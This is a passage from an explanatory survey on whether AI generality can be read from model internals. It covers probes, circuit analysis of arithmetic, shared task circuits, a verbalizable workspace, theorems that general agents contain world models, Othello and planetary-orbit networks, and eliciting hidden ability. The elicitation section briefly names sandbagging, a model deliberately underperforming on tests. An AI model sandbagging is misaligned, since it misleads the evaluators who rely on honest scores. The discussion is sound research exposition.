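A probe for generality must also work on kinds of task it was not trained on, and splitting a benchmark at random does not test this. A probe trained on mathematics may have learned that the model usually fails problems about counting arrangements. That helps predict whether the model will solve new mathematics problems, but not whether it can translate a contract.

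A proper test would leave whole kinds of task out of the probe's training, each with plenty of successes and failures. It would report false alarms as well as correct warnings, and check the probe's calibration on the kinds left out. If the probe predicted success better than both the other models' average success rate and probes trained on those models' activations, that would be evidence of a signal of success common to many kinds of task.

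The existing results fall short of this. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer between mathematics and programming. They describe earlier work by Cencerrado and colleagues, who subtracted a model's average activations on questions it got wrong from its average activations on questions it got right, and used the resulting direction to predict success on new questions. The predictions were good for factual questions but worse for GSM8K arithmetic, where the AUROC was about 0.6 to 0.7.

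Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on Humanity's Last Exam and applied them to GSM8K and to a harder mathematics competition, AIME. The classifiers flagged 90 to 100% of the problems that the models failed. The paper does not report what share of solved problems they also flagged, and the result means little without that figure. If a model fails 75 of 1,500 GSM8K problems, a classifier that flags every problem catches all 75 failures but also flags the 1,425 problems that the model solves. The paper does report false alarms for its mixed mathematics test, at a rate of at most 4%, but those classifiers had trained on similar problems. Classifiers trained on GSM8K did not transfer, because the models fail too few of its problems for a classifier to learn from.

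Kim and Moon tested their probes more strictly, on whole kinds of task left out of training, and found no signal particular to the model. They also fine-tuned three of the models to state their own accuracy on some kinds of task, then asked about others. Before this training, the models overestimated their accuracy on the unseen kinds by 13 to 16 points on average. Afterwards, they were within about 2 points. Yet when asked which of two unseen kinds they would do better on, they chose correctly only 48 to 68% of the time, while choosing the kind with the higher average accuracy among other models was correct at least 94% of the time.

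Therefore, only the model's overall level of performance carried over to new kinds of task, and a quick benchmark also measures that. To rank the kinds by how well the model will do on them, an evaluator does better to look up other models' results. No such results exist for a kind of task that no model has tried, and none of these experiments shows that a probe can take their place.

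## Can circuits separate a general method from many special ones?

A probe can predict whether a model will solve a problem without showing what method the model uses. The method matters most for unfamiliar tasks. For example, two programs might add numbers below 1,000 in different ways. One works column by column and carries digits. The other applies thousands of narrow rules, such as "if both numbers are between 400 and 420, the answer is between 800 and 840". With enough rules, the second program can match the first program's 100% score on any test with numbers below 1,000, but only the column method also works for five-digit numbers.

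Researchers try to tell such methods apart by finding the model's circuit for a task, a subset of its components that accounts for its behaviour on that task. In GPT-2 Small, the attention heads that complete the sentence about John and Mary are part of such a circuit.

### How researchers find a circuit

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuits behind simple arithmetic in four open models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters. They paired each problem, such as "226 − 68 =", with one that has a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =". They ran the model on the second problem and saved its activations, then ran it on the first while replacing the output of one attention head or MLP block with the saved version. If the swap makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely, that component matters for the calculation. They repeated this for every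 component and ranked the components by their average effect over 100 problems for each operation.

Every swap needs its own run of the model, which becomes too expensive when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons to test. Many researchers therefore estimate the effects with a method called attribution patching. The score of component $i$ is

$$s_i = (a_i - a'_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i},$$

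where $a_i$ is its activation on the original problem, $a'_i$ is its activation on the contrast problem, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer. If the two activations are 2.0 and 0.5, and $m$ rises by 0.1 for each unit of activation, the score is 0.15. One backward pass, like those in training, gives the derivatives for all components at once. The estimate treats $m$ as changing in a straight line, which is only roughly true.

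The top-ranked components are a candidate circuit, and the last step is to test whether they are enough. Researchers leave the circuit alone and replace all other activations with averages or with values from the contrast problem. They then calculate the circuit's faithfulness,

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m - m_0}.$$

Here $m$ is the intact model's score, $m_C$ is the score with only the circuit intact, and $m_0$ is the score with everything replaced. Scores of 10, 8.8 and 2 would give a faithfulness of 0.85. The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B averaged a faithfulness of 0.96 over the four basic operations, on problems the model solves correctly.

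### A bag of heuristics

In that circuit, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks in the second half of the model build up the answer there. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough for each operation. Most of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. For example, one is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the answers in that range.

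A single neuron of this kind cannot pick out the answer, but several together can. If a second neuron boosts answers ending in 8 and a third boosts answers from 140 to 160, then 158 is the only answer that all three boost.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons with at least one such pattern. When the team switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because neurons for other patterns still supported the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a store of memorised answers. In Pythia-6.9B the heuristics emerged gradually over training, with no sudden change of method like the one in grokking.

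A bag of heuristics may differ less from an algorithm than its name suggests. The modular addition network also adds up several signals, each of which fits some wrong answers almost as well as the right one, yet its method covers every question. The bag of heuristics is unreliable because many of its neurons stay inactive on some problems that fit their pattern. When Llama3-8B gave a wrong answer, plenty of neurons matched the problem, but together they supported the right answer slightly less than usual.

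Nikankin and colleagues also compiled the list of patterns themselves, so they could have missed some more regular relation among the neurons. The models they studied treat a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. Models that split numbers into digits might use a different method. The result is from 2024 and concerns answers produced in one step. A model that writes out its working can carry digits in the text, whatever its neurons do within a step.

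### One circuit for several formats

Even a bag of narrow rules can be general in one respect, if the model also uses it when the same problem is written in a different format. Unlike people, language models that can work out 44 + 22 often cannot work out "forty-four plus twenty-two". In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits explain the difference. They tested 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Each problem had two or three numbers, each with two or three digits, and half required carrying.

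The contrast problem swapped plus and minus signs, so 44 + 22 became 44 − 22. The team defined $m$ as the model's preference between its own two answers, whether or not they were right. The method therefore needs no answer key and works even in formats where the model usually fails. Each model's numeric circuit was the top 1% of its MLP neurons by average score on the digit problems.

The team measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of neurons they share divided by the number that belong to either. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of each circuit's neurons are also in the other, whereas two random selections would share about 1%.

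| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Formats with more overlap were easier, and models with more overlap tended to do better. But with only 13 models, a correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true value from about 0.34 to 0.92. The correlations are also not adjusted for model size, which may explain both the greater overlap and the better scores.

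Overlap may also be low partly because models often answer incorrectly. The typical model gets 93% of the Italian problems wrong, so its Italian circuit mostly reflects how it produces wrong answers. We would expect that circuit to differ from one that produces right answers.

The evidence from individual problems is stronger. For each problem written in words, the team added up the scores of the neurons in the numeric circuit, a sum they call the loading. Models were more likely to solve problems with a higher loading, and this relation was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. The median correlations were about 0.3 to 0.4. The loading predicts failure better than success, because models almost always failed when it was low, but success was far from certain when it was high.

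The relation also held when de Varda and colleagues actually swapped activations instead of estimating the effect. They ran each model on the contrast problem but set the numeric circuit's neurons to their activations from the original problem. The more this restored the preference for the original answer, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much larger than for random sets of neurons.

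The team compared the loading with simpler predictors on Llama-3.1-8B. Two were probes trained on 2,000 digit problems to predict whether the model's answer would be right. Two others came from the output probabilities, and the better of these was entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens just before it answers.

| Format | Variance in correctness attributed to loading | Variance attributed to entropy |
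|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as both probes in every format, and it remained significant when the analysis included all the rival measures. But entropy takes much less compute, requires no access to the internals, and clearly predicted better in Spanish and Italian. The argument for using loading is that it adds some information and points to a mechanism.

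De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are sets of active neurons and that they do not know what these neurons compute. The numeric circuit could be an algorithm or a collection of heuristics, and the model could reuse either for problems written in words. High overlap between circuits therefore suggests that a skill will carry over to another format, but not that it will carry over to longer numbers.

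### The same task in different prompts

Reuse also helps explain why a model's success depends on how people phrase a request. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They presented each task both as an instruction and as a series of examples, and looked for attention heads whose output, translated into words, names the task. For capitals, one head's output corresponds to words like "cities". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on average, 73% of these heads were the same for both kinds of prompt.

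The heads were more active when the model answered correctly. The team averaged activations from successful prompts, scaled them up and inserted them into failed ones, and this corrected some of the answers. This suggests that a model can have a reusable mechanism for a task and still fail because the prompt activates it too weakly.

The head whose output means "cities" in the capitals task is also used in a task of naming the company that makes a product, where its output means "companies". Two tasks can therefore share a component that does different things in each.

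### Shared components without shared computation

If circuits can show that a model has a general method, the circuits for related tasks should overlap more than those for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the John-and-Mary task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions. For each task, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples, then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits.

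They also compared whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which number from a few hundred to about 1,200 per model, with individual neurons, which number over 200,000. The ranges in the table cover two methods of scoring components.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 78–89% | about 4% |
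| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7–5.4 points | 27–29 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and blocks are consistent from one example to the next, but they are barely specific to the task. For example, removing the circuit for colour questions damages science answers about as much as removing the circuit for science questions. Circuits made of neurons are specific to the task, but the neurons in them mostly change from one example to the next.

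In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, a common default behaviour in language models. The overlap does not show that these components are the model's general intelligence, because they may store facts, adjust positions or convert tokens into a usable form for any task.

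Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the components of the addition circuit that were not also in the comparison circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. Some of the components used for arithmetic therefore seem to be separate, even at the level of heads and blocks.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) ran into the same problem in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they compared five tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five that require facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation. Their circuits consisted of connections between components, and they chose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

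The median overlap between circuits was only 0.11, but every circuit contained every MLP block. Hanna and colleagues call these shared blocks an "MLP backbone". The backbone is weak evidence that the tasks share a computation, because each MLP block is very large, with 8,192 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B. If addition uses 200 of a block's neurons and verb agreement uses a different 200, both circuits contain the block, but the tasks share none of its neurons.

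A more direct test is to keep only one task's circuit intact and measure how well the model performs another task. The median faithfulness, or share of the model's performance that the circuit recovered, was 0.11 between two tasks about form and 0.14 between two of the other kind, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between tasks of different kinds. The tasks fell into groups that overlap had not revealed, but even within a group, one task's circuit typically recovered little of the model's performance on another.

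In the arithmetic study, de Varda and colleagues measured overlap between neurons, so shared MLP blocks cannot explain their result. Li and Subramani found almost no overlap between neuron circuits for unrelated tasks, which makes the arithmetic study's overlap of 0.145 more impressive. But de Varda and colleagues did not compare the numeric circuit with one for an unrelated task in the same models. That comparison would have shown whether 0.145 is high for those models.

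The choice of scoring method adds further doubt. In Li and Subramani's tests, the circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 at the level of heads and blocks, but the circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Overlap values are therefore comparable only if the same method produced them.

### Several mechanisms for one task

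Finding one circuit with high faithfulness for a task is no evidence that the model uses one method for it. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with a task called entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition, so the two mechanisms are clearly different. Yet a single circuit fitted to the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, because it included connections from both mechanisms.

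Rai and colleagues looked for several mechanisms within each task. They made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested each circuit on the other variants. They used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Circuits work in both directions | In one direction only | In neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
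| John-and-Mary sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In only 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for naming the object in the first box mentioned had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth box, though a person would regard these as the same task.

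About three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the total is not a general rate. Repeated sequences transferred perfectly. Transfer in only one direction may also mean that one mechanism contains the other. In one addition pair, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two did not work for three. This could happen if the model adds three numbers by adding two and then adding the third.

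Overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in one, and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither. To learn whether a mechanism carries over to a new variant, an evaluator should run the circuit on that variant, not just count shared parts.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by their attribution scores, then looking for a separate circuit for each group. This grouping separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant. For the remaining pairs, it did not consistently reveal more structure than random grouping.

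Comparing circuits between models is even harder, partly because the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. The third head in one model need not correspond to the third head in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which circuits in two models could correspond: in their function, position, timing during training, connections to other parts, and geometry.

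Trott tracked heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine differently initialised versions of each. The heads typically appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably. Researchers can therefore check whether two models have a mechanism with the same function, but they cannot measure how much circuits overlap between models, as they can within a single model. De Varda and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each model its own reference circuit.

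### A workspace shared by many tasks

Researchers found each of these circuits by first choosing a task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) instead looks for a mechanism that serves many tasks at once. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. In that theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work mostly in isolation, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that all of them can read.

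The researchers, who work at Anthropic, searched for internal representations that a model could put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

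The team's Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual output step. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce at some point, on average over many contexts. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

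Only a few such words are strongly active at a time, and the team calls the space of their combinations the J-space. It holds a small part of the model's internal information and works like a workspace only in the middle layers. Its directions also connect with the model's weights more broadly than other directions do, which would be expected if many circuits read and write this format.

When the team suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently, parsed its input and made many automatic inferences, but struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, the team trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. It also behaved better without interruption, and deleting the new concepts from the J-space largely reversed the improvement. Both results suggest that the model uses these representations rather than merely containing them.

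This is a better candidate for a domain-general mechanism than the 17 shared components in Llama-3.2-3B, because suppressing it has a selective effect. Damage to a single general ability like Spearman's should also be selective, sparing functions that do not depend on it. Removing an MLP block that every task needs, by contrast, would damage fluent writing as well.

The parallel with the brain is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a transformer has no obviously separate processors, and that information passes through its layers once instead of circulating. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, were among the experts invited to respond in Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their commentary,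 *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), explains that the research was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

A workspace is a way of organising information, however, not a scale of intelligence, and a model could have one and still reason badly with what it contains. Measuring the workspace's size would not solve this, because the size depends on how many words researchers allow in a combination and on which concepts are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call the first of these settings somewhat arbitrary. To use the size as a measure of generality, researchers would have to define it independently of both factors and then show that it adds information beyond parameter count and a quick benchmark.

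## Must a general agent contain a model of its world?

Beth's map lets her work out where each turn will take her, even on the way to places she has never visited. A world model is a representation that can be used to predict the consequences of actions or events. If every sufficiently general AI system had to contain one, researchers would know to look for it inside any such system, whatever its design.

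In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a world model, because an agent can respond to the world directly and treat it as its own best model. In reply, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The term "world model" is used loosely, though the theorem defines it more narrowly. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists uses that range from video generators to learned simulators, and notes that some people count even a rule for choosing actions as a world model.

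### Goals of increasing depth

The theorem applies to a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other, so no action is irreversible. The agent always sees the current state and never chooses at random. A world model here is an estimate of every transition probability with bounded error.

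A simple goal is to reach some state or take some action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The number of simple goals in the sequence is the overall goal's depth. A composite goal offers alternatives, such as a maintenance robot's goal of either repairing a machine or finding an engineer, where doing either might count as success.

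An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ at depth $n$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time and $\delta = 0.2$, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. Failing at a goal that no agent could achieve does not raise the failure rate.

### What a choice reveals

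Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. We don't know this number, but we want to find out whether the robot does. We give it a composite goal involving ten pushes. It succeeds if it first turns on a red light and the door then opens at most $k$ times, or if it first turns on a blue light and the door then opens more than $k$ times. The robot can't affect the odds of the door opening, so it should choose the light that gives it the better chance of success.

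| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

As we raise $k$, an optimal robot switches from blue to red at $k = 7$, so we estimate the probability as 0.7. A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 must switch there too. Choosing red at $k = 6$ would give it a 35% chance of success, but it needs at least 0.8 times the 65% chance that blue gives, or 52%. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate could range from 0.6 to 0.8.

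Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome gives a model of the whole world. Each push adds two steps to the goal, one for returning to the door and pushing it and one for the outcome. The light adds a single step overall, so a goal with ten pushes has depth 21.

### The error bound

Write $p$ for the true value of a transition probability and $\hat p$ for the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

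$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}}.$$

In the door example, with a failure rate of 0.2, the error is at most 0.16 at depth 21 and at most 0.051 at depth 201 (100 pushes). Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. Even if the robot achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.046 at depth 2,001.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. With only ten pushes, an optimal robot makes the same choices for every probability below about 6.7%, because the door will then probably not open at all. The robot could treat a 5% chance as zero and still choose optimally.

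Richens and colleagues show in a second theorem that agents that pursue only immediate goals do not need a world model. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result, but not how likely that result is. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, so we could not infer the probabilities from its choices.

### Testing the extraction

The team tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 to 0.031 as the maximum goal depth rose from 10 to 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell from 0.171 to 0.155. Longer goals helped these agents so little that most of the remaining error probably came from what they had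 learned.

The extraction procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem gave no guarantee for them. However, the agents had been built to learn an explicit world model and plan with it, although the procedure had no access to that model. The experiment shows that well-chosen questions can recover a world model, but not that an agent built without one will develop one.

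### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, and it may see only partial or ambiguous observations of the state. However, the failure rate must be below one half, because otherwise the agent could choose between the lights by tossing a coin every time, which would reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser, as the figures for the door at a failure rate of 0.2 show.

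| Goal depth | Maximum error, original theorem | Maximum error, extension |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 201 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

Surprisingly, the result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. Our robot could wander blindly, pushing whatever is in front of it, and it would eventually push the door ten times. It needs to know the odds only when it chooses a light, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and might fail if the agent is penalized for being slow. Both conditions are common in practice, so we can infer little about real systems from this part of the extension.

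Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. We could ask the robot to choose between three openings in a row and a single failure to open. Their chances are $0.7^3 = 0.343$ and 0.3, so an optimal robot chooses the three openings. If we ask for four openings instead, their chance drops to 0.24 and the robot chooses the failure. These two choices alone place the probability of an opening between 0.68 and 0.73.

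### What the theorem does not prove

The theorem shows that general competence requires a world model, but having a world model does not guarantee general competence. A chess program that encodes the rules can predict exactly how any move will change the board, but if it picks its moves at random, it will lose to a beginner. Finding an accurate world model inside a system therefore does not prove that the system is generally competent, because the system also needs a way to use the model to choose good actions.

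The word "contain" can also mislead, because the theorem does not show where in the agent the model is or what form it takes. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, not its weights, so it works on a system whose weights are secret. The weights and activations must carry the same information as the choices, since they produce them. But a giant table that listed the right first action for every goal would also contain a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

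The theorem also concerns new goals in a familiar world. Beth's map of one town would satisfy the theorem in that town but be useless in the next. In earlier work, Richens and Tom Everitt showed that agents that adapt to changes in their environment must have learned a causal model. Knowing how often the door opens is enough for any goal that involves the door as it is now, but to predict what will happen after somebody oils the hinges, the robot needs to know why the door sticks.

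The theorem is more useful for setting an upper limit on ability. Suppose the procedure gives 0.5 for our door at depth 201, an error of 0.2. The bound then implies a failure rate of at least 0.95, so on at least one goal of depth 201 or less, the robot achieves at most about 5% of the best possible success rate. One badly wrong probability can therefore rule out general competence at long goals, but detecting the error requires knowing the true probability.

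If no one could learn an environment's dynamics from the available data, no agent trained on that data could reliably achieve goals that take many steps there. This result would be hard to apply to a large language model, because the proof assumes a finite set of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and an agent that can at least attempt every goal in the test.

### The board inside an Othello network

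Researchers have looked for world models more directly in networks trained on games. The best-known example is the Othello network that Grzankowski discusses, in which probes found a record of the board that affects the predicted moves. This is evidence that the network represents the current state of the board, but a world model in the theorem's sense must also predict how each move changes the board.

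Later work complicated the finding. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which probe results depended on whether the researchers described the board in the standard way or inverted it according to whose turn it was. It also cites a 2024 analysis that found a bag of heuristics inside an Othello network, much like the one Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic.

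Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether networks use the board when they learn something new. They started with networks already trained to predict moves in Othello and created 100 small datasets. In each dataset, they labelled board positions 0 or 1 at random, so sequences of moves that led to the same board had the same label. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset and examined the labels it gave to other sequences.

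A network that bases its answers on the board should give the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers when the boards differ. The team scored each property, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. They also ran the test on a much simpler world, a line of five positions where a piece moves left, moves right or stays put.

| World and network | Same state, same answer | Different states, different answers |
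|---|---|---|
| Othello, transformer with random starting weights | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, transformer trained on games | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Line, transformer trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Line, LSTM trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Training on Othello games did not bring the transformer closer to the ideal on either score, although around 90% or more of the moves it ranked first were legal. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, which likely explains this result. When the team fine-tuned networks to draw the board, the boards they drew were often wrong but had exactly the right set of legal moves. This makes sense because the original training rewarded the networks only for predicting the next move.

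The test measures how a network learns, so it can't rule out that a network represents the board accurately but brief fine-tuning fails to exploit that representation. But if generality means learning new tasks efficiently, a representation that the network can't use for new tasks contributes little to generality. Networks with better scores on the test also did better when they learned new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which colour has more pieces.

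### Planets without gravity

The same team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$. His laws apply to much more than orbits.

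To test whether the transformer had learned Newton's law of gravitation, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions for our own solar system were poor when it was given 1% of the true forces as examples. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison method that received the true masses and positions.

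This result does not contradict the theorem, because the transformer is a predictor with one task, not an agent with many goals. In the theorem's sense, the transformer has an excellent model of how planets move, at least for systems like those it was trained on, but it lacks the underlying quantity it would need to answer a new kind of question about the same planets.

### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the failure on how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the vectors for two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for two random words, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues examined the published weights, a linear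 readout of the vectors accounted for 86% of the variance in the coordinates. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't calculate distances accurately, so it can't accurately calculate gravitational forces, which depend on distance.

They replaced the bins with ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up quickly when the network predicted many steps ahead, and the predicted path sometimes ran into the sun. To train the network to recover from such errors, they added noise to the training inputs. Finally, they varied how many past positions the network could see and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity in its activations.

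| Past positions visible | Variance explained, gravitational force | Variance explained, size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

A network given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, while one given only two positions seems to compute the force. The difference is one of degree, since both networks carry most of the information about both the ellipse and the force. Still, it shows that whether researchers find a particular law inside a network can depend on design details that have little to do with the network's size or the amount of data.

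But the remedy may not work on the original problem. Liu and colleagues simulated a single planet around a sun whose pull was always the same, whereas the star's mass in the original data varied by up to a factor of ten. A network can work out from two positions where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls on it, so it would need a longer history. Their evidence comes from probes, which can't show that the two-position network would learn new physics tasks more easily. They speculate that it would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

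The network given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately than the one given two. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from the latest two. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour a method that captures less of the underlying physics.

Both teams could check for the right law only because they already knew it, which is why they chose orbits and simple games. Nobody has a comparable list of states and laws for the world that a large language model learns about from text.

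## Can internals reveal ability that a model does not show?

A test score records what a model did under one set of conditions. Lucky guesses aside, it is a lower bound on how well the model can do on those questions, because the model might do better under other conditions. Elicitation is the attempt to find a model's best performance by using better prompts, tools or further training.

A model can score below its ability for at least four reasons. The prompt may be poor. Testers may leave out a tool that users will have, such as a calculator, or use a weak harness (the software that manages the model's memory, tools and repeated attempts). The model's activations may contain an answer that does not appear in its output. Or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

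These causes need different remedies. A probe is unlikely to help when the model lacks a tool such as a calculator, because activations recorded without the tool do not show what the model would do with it. Most research on internals concerns the last two causes.

### Recognising an answer the model never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures unexpressed knowledge by pairing every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one. A model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. If the probe ranks more pairs correctly than any output-based score does, the model has hidden knowledge.

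One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B's probability of writing the answer was higher for the right one in three pairs. Its probability of calling the answer true, when asked, was higher for the right one in five, and the probe ranked the right one higher in all eight.

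The probe scored on average 40% higher than the best output-based method across 1,700 factual questions and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

But the probe can only pick out a correct answer that is already among the candidates. When Gekhman and colleagues used it to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the right answer wherever sampling had missed it, which a user who doesn't know the answer can't do. They also compared the probe with only three output-based scores, so a better output-based score might close some of the gap.

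### The gap on multiple-choice questions

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained probes to predict the correct option from the residual stream. They then compared the probes' predictions with the options the models chose.

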